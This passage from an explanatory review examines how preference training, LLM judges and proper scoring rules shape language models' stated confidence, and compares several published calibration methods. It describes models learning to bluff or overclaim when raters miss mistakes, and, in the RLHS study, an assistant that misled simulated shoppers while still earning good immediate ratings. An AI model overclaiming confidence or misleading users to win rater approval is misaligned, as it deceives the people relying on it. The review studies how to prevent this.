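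| PPO with some prompts asking for confidence | 59.2% | 0.388 | 0.533 |
| The same, with the retrained reward model | 59.9% | 0.307 | 0.562 |
| The same, with adjusted scores | 59.7% | 0.298 | 0.563 |

Ordinary PPO hardly changed either measure on average, and ECE rose in only 11 of the 24 cases, although Leng and colleagues describe it as worsening calibration. But when a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, so that the biased reward model could reward high numbers directly, AUROC fell below its level before PPO in 20 of the 24 cases. On one counting task it was exactly 0.5 for Llama, no better than chance. This is the most direct evidence so far that optimising against a reward model can remove information from a model's stated confidence, though there was little information to lose because AUROC was already close to chance before PPO.

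Both modified methods prevented this loss and lowered ECE, but their AUROC was no better than before PPO. They seem mainly to have lowered the models' overall confidence. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By that estimate, average confidence was about 95% after supervised tuning, 98% after PPO with confidence prompts, and 90% with either modified method. The score adjustment also doesn't encourage intermediate values. The adjusted reward is linear in confidence, so it is highest when a model states 10 for answers with above-average expected scores and 0 for the rest.

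A DPO version of the method did make the model's confidence more informative. Ordinary DPO had left Mistral's average AUROC at 0.56, the same as after supervised tuning. Further training that rewarded high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones raised AUROC to 0.63 and reduced ECE from 0.36 to 0.22. Training on the same answers without the confidence terms produced more than half of the fall in ECE but only about a fifth of the gain in AUROC.

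### Language models as judges

Researchers and developers often use language models in place of human raters, and these models can also penalise expressed doubt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a test in which five models graded answers to trivia questions against a reference answer. The researchers added phrases expressing certainty (strengtheners) or doubt (weakeners) without changing the answers' content. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers in their plain form, 91.2% with strengtheners and 73.7% with weakeners. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 95.0%, 90.1% and 47.8%. GPT-4-turbo, however, accepted slightly more of these answers when they had weakeners.

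In a second task, judges compared answers from GPT-4o with answers from the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers 58.6% of the time, but adding weakeners to them reduced this to 22.8%. A developer who chose between models on this basis could discard the better one because its answers expressed more uncertainty. These judges are old, and the bias generally shrank as models became more capable, so newer judges may be less affected.

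Human judges did not share the bias when they had the correct answers. Nine people, three per style, graded 100 of the trivia answers. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers, 87.3% for strengthened ones and 87.0% for weakened ones. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, who had to look up the facts themselves, were strongly affected by tone. The tasks differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests tone influences people most when checking takes effort.

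### When boldness pays

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how the difficulty of checking could produce both overclaiming and hedging. Suppose an answer is right with probability p. If the model states it boldly, it earns 1 unless the answer is wrong and the rater notices. The rater notices a wrong answer with probability d, and the model then loses L. A hedged answer earns h either way. The expected reward for boldness is

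p + (1 − p)(1 − d) − (1 − p)dL = 1 − (1 − p)d(1 + L).

This is greater than h when

p > 1 − (1 − h)/(d(1 + L)).

Suppose h is 0.5. If raters notice every mistake and the penalty for a mistake is 1, a confident answer scores better on average than a hedged one when the model is more than 75% sure. If raters notice only one mistake in five and the penalty is still 1, the threshold is negative, so a confident answer always scores better, even when it is certainly wrong. If they notice every mistake and the penalty is 9, the threshold rises to 95%.

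Suppose the model serves users best by hedging only when its confidence is below 75%, given that users eventually discover every mistake and lose 1 point for each. Raters who miss most mistakes would then teach the model to overclaim. Raters who notice every mistake but deduct 9 points for each would teach it to hedge even when its confidence is between 75% and 95%.

The same raters can encourage both hedging and overclaiming, depending on how often they catch mistakes. With a penalty of 9, the bar for answering confidently is 95% on questions where they catch every mistake, 75% where they catch one in five, and zero where they catch one in twenty. A model trained by these raters might hedge on school arithmetic and bluff about the life of a minor composer. Testing it only on arithmetic would support the hedging hypothesis, while testing it only on obscure biographies would support the overclaiming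 hypothesis.

Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that raters' checking may be weak. If raters notice 9% of the mistakes in assertive texts, a penalty of 1 is far too small to discourage bluffing. The penalty would have to be about 21 to make answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. An assertive tone also makes mistakes harder to notice, which further increases the reward for being assertive.

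The reward raters give a hedged answer, h, also matters. If they catch every mistake and the penalty is 1, a confident answer earns more on average than a hedged one only when its chance of being right is above 60% for an h of 0.2, or above 90% for an h of 0.8. Raters who are biased against weakeners give a low h. InstructGPT's contractors, whose instructions asked them to reward epistemic humility, may have given a high one.

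Real training is messier than this, because raters don't apply fixed penalties and a hedged answer usually gets more reward when it is right than when it is wrong. The model also needs an estimate of p for each question. If it can't distinguish its good answers from its bad ones, it can only use one style for all of them. With a bar of 75% and an average accuracy of 80%, it would then get the most reward by answering every question boldly. Because preference training multiplies an answer's odds by exp(reward/β), even a small average advantage for one style can become a strong tendency.

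### What a choice between bold and hedged loses

A model that can only answer boldly or hedge expresses two levels of confidence, and the threshold between them determines how much information is lost. Suppose again that the model knows its chance of being right on each question, and that these chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The last column below gives the resolution that remains, as a share of the resolution of exact probabilities.

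| Catch rate d and penalty L | Bar for boldness | Share of answers stated boldly | Bold answers right | Hedged answers right | Resolution kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 1 | none | 100% | 50% | – | 0% |
| 1 and 1 | 75% | 25% | 87.5% | 37.5% | 56% |
| 1 and 9 | 95% | 5% | 97.5% | 47.5% | 14% |

Heavy penalties make confident answers very reliable, but nearly all other answers then sound equally unsure, so one with a 90% chance of being right sounds the same as one with a 10% chance. Weak checking makes every answer sound equally sure, which is even less informative.

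With only two styles, every user also has to accept the raters' threshold for a bold answer. Someone choosing a film might accept an answer that is 60% likely to be right, while someone checking a drug dose might want 99%. Both could apply their own standard if the model stated a probability, but not if it only chose between a bold and a hedged style, because a bold answer might have a 76% or a 99% chance of being right.

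## What rating rules would reward claims that are both bold and right?

A model learns to bluff if raters miss most of its mistakes, and to hedge if they punish every mistake heavily. A better rule would reward a bold claim only when the model knows enough to justify it. Proper scoring rules do this if someone knows the right answer and training uses the scores themselves. They no longer do it when training uses only which of two answers scored better, which is usually all that preference data records.

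### Why a proper score pays for knowledge

By the formula given earlier, a forecaster who honestly reports a probability p expects a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%. Lower scores are better, so honest forecasters expect to do better the more confident they are. But exaggerating confidence worsens the expected score, to 0.41 for someone who believes 50% and reports 90%.

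Now suppose this forecaster can look up a clue that is equally likely to move their belief to 90% or 10%. Either way, their expected score improves from 0.25 to 0.09. Any clue helps because the graph of p(1 − p) is an arch. A clue spreads the forecaster's possible beliefs around the starting point without changing their average, so the average of p(1 − p) over those beliefs is lower than its value at the starting point. The expected improvement is the variance of the new beliefs, which is the resolution that the clue adds. It is 0.4² = 0.16 here, but only 0.01 for a weak clue that moves the belief to 60% or 40%.

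Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, cite the general result that any strictly convex function gives a strictly proper score. Turning the arch upside down, so that higher is better, gives a bowl whose height is the reward an honest forecaster expects. If the forecaster reports q instead of their true belief, their expected reward is the height, at their true belief, of the straight line that touches the bowl at q. That line is below the bowl everywhere else, so misreporting always lowers the expected reward, and the same curve rewards honesty as well as information.

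The argument assumes that the forecaster can't choose the claims. A model that writes freely could get an excellent Brier score by making only obvious claims. It could also give a wrong answer on purpose with 0% confidence, since p(1 − p) is zero at p = 0 as well as at p = 1. A rule for claims that are bold and right must therefore reward correct answers as well as accurate confidence.

### Why picking a winner spoils the incentive

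If an event has a 70% chance of happening and a rival forecasts 70%, a forecaster who says 71% gets the better score whenever the event happens, and so wins 70% of the time. The exaggeration worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.0001. The rival can respond with 72%. If both know the true chance and care only about winning, neither can safely stop before 100%, because the higher forecast wins 70% of the time. This happens even though the judge knows the outcome and scores every forecast correctly.

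After such a race, forecasts are 100% for every event with a chance above 50% and 0% for every event with a chance below 50%. If the true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, these forecasts still keep three-quarters of the resolution. But taken at face value, they average a Brier score of 0.25, the same as forecasting 50% every time, whereas honest forecasts would average 0.167.

*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) studies a less extreme case, in which forecasters care about both their score and their rank. It finds that they should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe, which can make well-calibrated people look overconfident. A decision maker who understands this incentive can correct for it.

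Real contestants respond to this incentive. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, who modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games. He then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Preference training has the same structure, because RLHF and DPO usually record which answer a rater preferred and not by how much. Suppose a rater with an answer key compares two replies that differ only in saying 71% or 70%, across many events that each have a 70% chance of happening. The rater will prefer 71% whenever the event happens, which is about seven times in ten. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these choices would score the 71% reply higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With a β of 0.1, training would then add about 8.5 to the log-odds of the model saying 71% rather than 70%. Preference training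 can therefore reward overclaiming even when raters have the right answers.

### Rewarding the margin

One solution, from Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, is to pay each forecaster their own score minus the average of the others' scores. A forecaster can't affect the others' scores, so subtracting them doesn't change which report is best. Against a rival who says 70%, a forecaster who says 71% gains 0.0059 if the event happens and loses 0.0141 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 70%, that is an average loss of 0.0001. Under the winner-takes-all rule, the 0.0059 gain counted as a full win.

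Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic contest with a single prize can always make honesty strictly the best policy, because there are only finitely many possible winners but infinitely many possible reports. They instead propose a lottery in which better scores give better odds. With two contestants, each one's chance of winning is one half plus half the margin by which their Brier score beats the other's. The forecaster who says 71% now wins 49.995% of the time, slightly less often than with an honest 70%.

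The lottery restores honest reporting but adds noise. In the earlier example of five versions of a model, the informed version had a Brier score of 0.150 and the constant version 0.240, so the lottery would pick the informed version only 54.5% of the time. When there are many independent events, Witkowski and colleagues run a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough events, the better forecaster almost certainly wins, but in this example it would take about 330 events to reach a 95% chance. The method also requires a score with fixed limits, which rules out the log score.

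Developers could use such a lottery to label pairs of answers for preference training. Training on the scores directly would avoid the added noise.

### Confidence targets

A simpler rule lets the model answer or decline. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under that grading, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. They propose stating a confidence target t in each question's instructions. A right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

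If the model's answer is right with probability c, it expects to earn

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when c is above t, so answering pays only when the model is surer than the target. A wrong answer costs 1 point at a target of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper gives the cost at 75% as 2, which is a slip, since that would set the bar at 67%.)

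Stating the target also lets one model serve users with different needs. Training with a single fixed penalty can't do this. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each penalty gives only one trade-off between accuracy and the share of questions answered.

A single target mainly penalises errors, because the model can still express only two levels of confidence. Many targets together reward finer distinctions. Suppose a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one costs t, which leaves the bar at t, and average over all targets from 0 to 1. A model that answers whenever the target is below p then earns p − p²/2 if it is right and −p²/2 if it is wrong. In both cases this equals

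½ · [y − (p − y)²],

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The result is half of correctness minus the Brier score. An honest model expects c²/2, which grows as its answers improve, so deliberately wrong answers no longer pay. This is a case of a general result cited by Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, that proper scores are mixtures of such threshold scores.

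Moon also tested whether models follow a stated target, using 12 versions of small open models at different stages of post-training. At a target of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. The models barely responded to the target even when Moon gave them the probability that their answer was right. Without the added line, all 12 scored worse at the 75% target than they would have by declining every question.

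Larger models may do somewhat better. Moon describes a later case study by Kalai's group in which four frontier models abstained more as the target rose, but at targets of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than they would have by always declining to answer. These results show that stating the rule in a prompt isn't enough, though training models on it might still work.

Another option is to recalibrate the model's confidence and apply the target outside the model. In Moon's tests, this guaranteed that a higher target never led to more answers. It also beat the "I abstain" prompt at a target of 50% when Moon recalibrated on the same kind of questions. But when Moon recalibrated on one trivia set and tested on another, it did worse than the prompt at a target of 75%. Preference training may make recalibration more necessary. In Moon's models, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was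 9.3 percentage points higher after preference optimization than after the supervised tuning before it.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Grading answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" ignores the size of an error and the many ways of expressing partial doubt. A single answer, such as a biography, may contain 20 claims, and an answer can be wrong only because the question was ambiguous. Some benchmarks also use language models as graders, which may mark a bluff as correct. If a grader accepts half of all wrong answers, then by the formula in the previous section, the confidence needed to justify answering drops from the stated 75% to 50%.

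### Scoring what the reader believes

For longer texts, a developer can score the reader's beliefs instead of the model's confidence. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) had a model write a paragraph on a topic, then asked a reader a related question. The reader used only the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers. The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer. The model could increase its reward by giving the right answer confidently or, when unsure, by dividing its confidence sensibly among several candidates.

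Band and colleagues started from Llama 2 7B. They sampled several paragraphs on each topic and had a stronger model merge them into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. They trained the model to imitate these summaries, then used reinforcement learning with a simulated reader, in which one model extracted candidate answers and another assigned them probabilities. They compared the resulting model with one rewarded only for factual accuracy. The results in the first row below come from an evaluation with human readers, and the others come from automated evaluation.

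| Test | Accuracy, factual reward | Accuracy, reader reward | ECE, factual reward | ECE, reader reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, human readers | 59.6% | 60.1% | 0.404 | 0.116 |
| Trivia, simulated readers | 63.3% | 64.7% | 0.367 | 0.108 |
| Biomedical questions | 38.0% | 38.9% | 0.620 | 0.342 |
| Claims in biographies | 39.9% | 46.8% | 0.601 | 0.266 |

For the model with the factual reward, accuracy and ECE add up to almost 1 in every row. Its readers therefore put nearly 100% confidence in whatever it claimed, which leaves almost no room for resolution. Much of the reader-reward model's improvement in ECE comes from expressing any doubt at all. But on trivia, its confidence covered a wide range and rose with accuracy, so it wasn't just stating its average accuracy every time.

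The method transferred only partly to other material, since an ECE of 0.342 on biomedical questions is still poor. The biographies also show the risk of letting a model choose its claims. The model that stated its confidence, even before reinforcement learning, made more accurate claims than the one trained with the factual reward. Band and colleagues attribute this to the first model making a larger share of less precise claims.

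### Scoring whether a listener accepts the answer

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) used ordinary DPO but changed what it rewarded. The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second model, acting as the listener, saw each reply with the answer blanked out, so it had to judge by how confident the reply sounded. Right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected tied for the top rank, followed by right answers that it rejected and then wrong answers that it accepted.

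Across three base models, this training raised the AUROC of the listener's confidence by an average of 20.7 points. For Mistral-7B it rose from 0.54 to 0.74, compared with 0.58 after DPO that rewarded only correct answers. Five human annotators then judged Mistral's answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves. The last column shows the resolution of their decisions, calculated with Murphy's formula.

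| Model | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of base-rate uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 31 of 37 | 32 of 42 | 1% |
| Mistral-7B with LACIE | 30 of 37 | 17 of 41 | 16% |

The model gave about as many right answers as before, but its wording now helped people tell which ones were right. The sample is small, but the training method was DPO, a form of preference training. So preference training can make a model's expressed confidence more informative if the comparisons reward that.

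The rule has weaknesses too. It ranks a doubtful wrong answer the same as a confident right one, so it doesn't reward knowing the answer. After training, Mistral declined 25% of the questions, up from 1%. On TruthfulQA, its truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, but its informativeness fell from 0.99 to 0.90. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues note that such a cautious ranking may not suit every use. The listener also only accepts or rejects each answer, so the rule rewards resolution only around the listener's threshold.

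### Feedback after the consequences

Raters can also judge an answer after seeing its consequences. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a shopping assistant knew the features of three products, and a simulated customer had to ask about them before deciding whether to buy. The customer rated the assistant either straight after the conversation (ordinary feedback) or after learning whether the purchase met their needs (hindsight feedback). A language model played the customer and simulated the consequences, so nobody had to wait for real ones. The simulation didn't depend on the assistant's claims, so the assistant couldn't improve the outcome by making a product sound better.

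Liang and colleagues then tested the trained assistants with 200 people. Ratings ran from 1 to 5. Utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase at the lowest price.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
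| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so people couldn't tell which assistant was misleading them until they saw the results. In the previous section's simple model, hindsight makes raters more likely to notice a mistake.

However, this kind of hindsight penalises overclaiming better than it penalises hedging. Participants who didn't buy anything learned nothing more, so they couldn't tell when excessive caution had put them off a good purchase. The remedy is to reveal what the rejected options would have been like, as Liang and colleagues did in one version of their simulation. The study also measured satisfaction and utility rather than calibration or resolution, so it doesn't show whether the assistant's confidence became more informative.

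### What each rule requires

These rules differ in what they need from developers and in how much they reward resolution.

| Rule | What it needs | Delay | Reward for resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper score on stated confidence | Right answers | None for known facts, but forecasts must wait | Full |
| Better-scoring answer of two | Right answers | Same | Partial, and it rewards exaggeration |
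| Single confidence target | Right answers and a choice of target | Same | Only around the target |
| Reader's forecast | Related questions with right answers, and a simulated reader | Same | Full, for the questions asked |
| Listener's acceptance | Right answers and a simulated listener | Same | Only around the listener's threshold |
| Hindsight feedback | Real or simulated consequences | Long if real, short if simulated | Indirect, through users' decisions |

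Simulating people makes the last three rules affordable. LACIE needed 100,000 sampled answers, each judged by the simulated listener, and RLHS used 11,000 simulated comparisons for each task. Using human readers or real purchases on that scale would be expensive. But a model may learn to satisfy the simulated person instead of a real one, so small tests on people, like those in all three studies, are still necessary.

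None of these rules works for claims that nobody can check. A simulated reader still needs an answer key, and a simulated purchase needs a list of the product's true features.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Peer prediction could substitute for an answer key by rewarding a rater according to how well their report predicts another rater's. Suppose a second rater calls a claim sound 80% of the time when it looks sound to the first rater, and 30% of the time when it looks unsound to the first. The scheme treats the first rater's "sound" as an 80% forecast that the second will say "sound", and their "unsound" as a 30% forecast. It then grades the forecast against the second rater's report using the Brier score, where lower is better. If the claim looks sound to the first rater, an honest report has an expected score of 0.16 and a false one 0.41. The first rater therefore does best by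 reporting honestly, as long as the second rater is honest.

But if both raters call every claim sound, each gets a score of 0.04, which is better than they would get by answering honestly. More elaborate versions are designed to remove this reward for empty agreement, but they can't easily remove errors that raters share. If an assertive tone fools both raters, they will honestly agree that a false claim is sound, and the scheme will reward them for it.

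## Does training on outcome scores recover calibration and resolution?

When questions have known answers, developers can reward a model directly for reporting its confidence honestly. The model gives an answer and a probability that it is right, a program checks the answer, and the reward includes a proper score for the probability. The usual algorithm samples several responses to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. It then makes responses with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable.

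This is close to Kilgour and Gerchak's rule, which gives each forecaster their own score minus the average of the others'. The rule rewards honesty as long as the size of this margin counts. But a common version of the algorithm divides the margins by their spread within the group, which can undermine the incentive to be honest. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and half of the samples forecast 70% and half 71%. After the division, the higher forecast gains as much when the event happens as it loses when it doesn't. Since the event is more likely to happen than not, training favours the exaggerated forecast, as in a winner-takes-all contest.

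### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The reward is

y − (p − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the stated confidence. This is twice the reward that came from averaging over all confidence targets in the previous section, so it too favours the most probable answer and an honest confidence.

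With the log score, the same formula can favor a deliberately wrong answer over the model's best one. If a model gives its best answer and accurately reports its chance c of being right, its expected reward is c − H(c), which is −0.19 when c is 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would receive 0, so it would have the higher expected reward whenever the best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues show that a bounded proper score avoids this problem if correctness has enough weight.

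They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so a good model should often be unsure. The comparison model was rewarded only for correctness. Each cell below gives the result on HotpotQA first, then the average over six other question sets.

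| Model and signal | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 39.7%, 53.3% | 0.54, 0.54 | 0.53, 0.41 | 0.53, 0.40 |
| Correctness only, stated confidence | 63.0%, 53.9% | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.37, 0.46 | 0.37, 0.46 |
| Correctness only, token probability | same | 0.72, 0.60 | 0.36, 0.42 | 0.36, 0.42 |
| Correctness only, separate classifier | same | 0.66, 0.58 | 0.22, 0.27 | 0.07, 0.24 |
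| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1%, 56.2% | 0.69, 0.68 | 0.21, 0.21 | 0.03, 0.21 |

The correctness-only model reported nearly 100% confidence in every answer, so its ECE and Brier score on HotpotQA both match its error rate of 0.37. Giving every answer a confidence of 63%, the model's accuracy, would have lowered the Brier score to 0.233. RLCR reached 0.21, so most of the improvement required no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The rest came from better ranking, but RLCR's Brier score was still only about a tenth lower than the score from using 63% for every answer.

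Much of the ranking information in RLCR's stated confidence may already have been available in the model's token probabilities. On HotpotQA, the token probabilities of the model trained only on correctness had a higher AUROC than RLCR's stated confidence. RLCR seems to have trained the model to state this information in words. On the other question sets, RLCR's stated confidence ranked answers better than those token probabilities did.

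RLCR also had the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a numerical confidence. The reward improved calibration more than this step did. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09, while the correctness-only model's was 0.34 even when the prompt asked for the analysis.

The results on mathematics were less favourable. After training on 15,000 problems, RLCR had an AUROC of 0.67 on mathematics and 0.60 on other subjects, against 0.47 and 0.52 for correctness-only training. A short supervised warm-up, using 500 analyses written by another model, raised RLCR's AUROCs to 0.78 and 0.66 but lowered accuracy on the other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

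### Scoring only the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of deliberately wrong answers by training only the model's stated confidence, not its answers. The model answers the question, then sees its answer as fixed text and gives a confidence from 0 to 10. The reward can therefore be the log score, which is ln p for a right answer and ln(1 − p) for a wrong one, where p is the confidence as a probability, kept just short of 0 and 1.

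The researchers applied the method to Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained. The last two rows below show the TriviaQA-trained model's results on subjects it had not been trained on.

| Question set | AUROC before, after | ECE before, after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.586, 0.859 | 0.346, 0.023 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.543, 0.639 | 0.282, 0.293 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 0.508, 0.665 | 0.448, 0.115 |

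Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 63.1%, so the rise in AUROC came from changes in the model's confidence scores. Rescaling the scores without changing their order could not have produced it. The trained model's confidence also ranked answers better than agreement among samples (AUROC 0.821) or a probe of the model's internal activations (0.817). This is strong evidence that a post-trained model whose stated confidence is nearly useless can learn to give informative confidence without learning to answer more questions correctly.

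Training may have done more than uncover a judgment the model already had, since feedback on thousands of trivia questions also teaches a model which kinds of trivia it tends to get wrong. The smaller gains on common-sense and medical questions suggest that some of what it learned was specific to trivia. On CommonsenseQA, ECE alone would have shown no improvement.

In four other models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, training by contrast improved ranking more than calibration. Their AUROCs on TriviaQA rose to between 0.865 and 0.907, but three of them still had ECEs of 0.09 to 0.15. For Qwen2.5-3B, training raised AUROC from 0.598 to 0.907 but left an ECE of 0.148. Ordinary recalibration might have fixed much of the remaining calibration error.

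### Five proper scores on the same forecasts

Factual questions let a model learn which topics it knows. Questions about news events are closer to ordinary forecasting, because the model must predict the outcome from earlier information. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions about events whose outcomes were already known, showing it only news from before a cutoff date. They then tested it on 965 other questions, sampling five forecasts for each.

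They trained five versions, each with a different proper score as the reward. Besides the log and Brier scores, they used the spherical score, which is the probability given to the actual outcome divided by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The other two, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8), are weighted averages of a penalty over confidence targets. If the event happens, a forecast of p loses 1 − q for every target q above p. If it doesn't, the forecast loses q for every target below p. Weighting all targets equally would give half the Brier score. Beta(2,8) puts the most weight on targets near 12.5%, and Beta(8,8) on targets near 50%.

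The algorithm compared eight forecasts of each event. The researchers left out the division by spread described above, to preserve each score's incentives. They also left out the drift penalty.

To explain the gains, they used a method that team members Ville Satopää and Philip Tetlock had developed with others. It assumes that the forecast and the outcome both depend on hidden, normally distributed signals, and splits the expected Brier score into contributions from bias, information and noise. *Bias* is a systematic shift, such as rating every event too likely. *Information* is variation in the forecasts that correlates with the outcomes, and *noise* is the remaining variation. The last three columns show how much each contributed to the improvement, as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score.

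| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC | Bias | Noise | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | – | – | – |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 6.4 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 6.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 3.7 | −1.6 | 3.7 |

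Most of the visible gain seems to be in calibration. The log reward cut ECE by 60% but raised AUROC by only 0.016. Bias corresponds to calibration error, and less bias accounts for more than half of the net gain under every reward. Information corresponds to resolution, while noise affects both calibration and resolution, as in the earlier example of the model that mixed up its own labels.

The formulas for AUROC and resolution allow a rough check on how much of the Brier gains came from resolution. If training spreads out the true frequencies behind the forecasts without changing the shape of their distribution, resolution grows with the square of AUROC's distance from 0.5. If we also use squared ECE as the remaining calibration error, better resolution accounts for about a quarter of the log version's Brier gain and two-fifths of the Brier version's, and better calibration accounts for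 the rest.

The model may have partly learned that most such events don't happen. The trained versions gave many more low probabilities than the untrained one, and only 28.5% of the test events happened, close to the 27.0% in training. This kind of correction might not carry over to questions with a different base rate. When Dai and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to two forecasting sites, it made forecasts worse on a third site.

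Taking the median of the untrained model's five forecasts also achieved some of the same effect without training. It lowered the Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179 and raised the AUROC to 0.742, slightly above that of single forecasts from the log-trained version. Averaging reduces noise, which was the log reward's main contribution besides lowering bias.

The evidence for differences between the rewards is weaker than the evidence for a gain over the untrained model. Turtel and colleagues trained each version once for the main comparison. When they repeated the log and Brier versions with three random seeds each, both had an average AUROC of 0.7395, so the Brier version's apparent lead in ranking disappeared. By their analysis, the Brier version still had more information, but also more noise. Average forecast length also ranged from 363 to 2,692 tokens depending on the reward, so the versions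 didn't use equal computing power.

The study also covers only one model and one set of news questions, with no matched model without preference training. It shows that training on outcome scores can improve a finished model's forecasts, but without that comparison it can't show whether preference training caused the errors that the outcome training corrected.

### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

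Damani and colleagues proved that the best possible policy under RLCR's reward is both accurate and calibrated. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that the two goals nevertheless conflict during training. They consider an overconfident model that is somewhat more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Improving accuracy shifts probability towards right answers, which raises average confidence. Improving calibration requires lowering it, so the two training steps partly counteract each other.

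The proof treats accuracy as a fixed target when it works out the calibration step, but training can also change accuracy. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40% of its attempts, stating 90% confidence when right and 80% when wrong. Its average confidence is 84%, or 44 points too high. If training raises its accuracy to 50% and changes nothing else, its average confidence rises to 85%, but the excess shrinks to 35 points. Shifting probability towards right answers can never widen this gap, because average confidence can't rise faster than accuracy. A trade-off in practice must come from something else, such as using a single reward for two tasks, which gives each a noisy signal.

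With their method, DCPO, the model writes its reasoning and answer, then its confidence, and each part gets its own reward. The reward for the reasoning and answer depends only on correctness. The reward for the confidence is minus the distance between the stated confidence and a target. That target combines the correctness of that answer with the share of right answers in the group. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and compared DCPO with correctness-only training and their own run of RLCR. Each cell gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC.

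| Test | Correctness only | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.0%, 0.105, 0.475 | 90.2%, 0.051, 0.782 | 90.2%, 0.049, 0.861 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 40.0%, 0.515, 0.556 | 32.8%, 0.224, 0.823 | 41.6%, 0.188, 0.914 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 32.0%, 0.393, 0.693 | 26.7%, 0.231, 0.785 | 31.4%, 0.223, 0.796 |

RLCR lost accuracy on two of these tests, but not on MATH-500, and it lost less than a percentage point in Damani and colleagues' experiments. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. Over all five mathematics tests, RLCR averaged 56.5%. The correctness-only model averaged 57.4% when it also had to state a confidence and 60.4% when it didn't, so most of the apparent drop in accuracy came from requiring a stated confidence. DCPO averaged 60.8% while also stating its confidence.

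DCPO improved the ranking of confidence scores as well as their scale. Separating the signals seems to matter, since without it average ECE doubled from 0.128 to 0.258 and accuracy fell by 3.5 points. However, the confidence reward is not a proper score, so the theory doesn't guarantee the good calibration observed in these tests. Suppose a model gets 70% of its attempts right and can't tell which, and the target is the average of the group's success rate and the individual answer's score (100% if right, 0% if wrong). The target is then 85% for right answers and 35% for wrong ones, and the model minimizes its average loss by always stating 85% instead of 70%. The tests also covered only the subject the model was trained on, mathematics or code.

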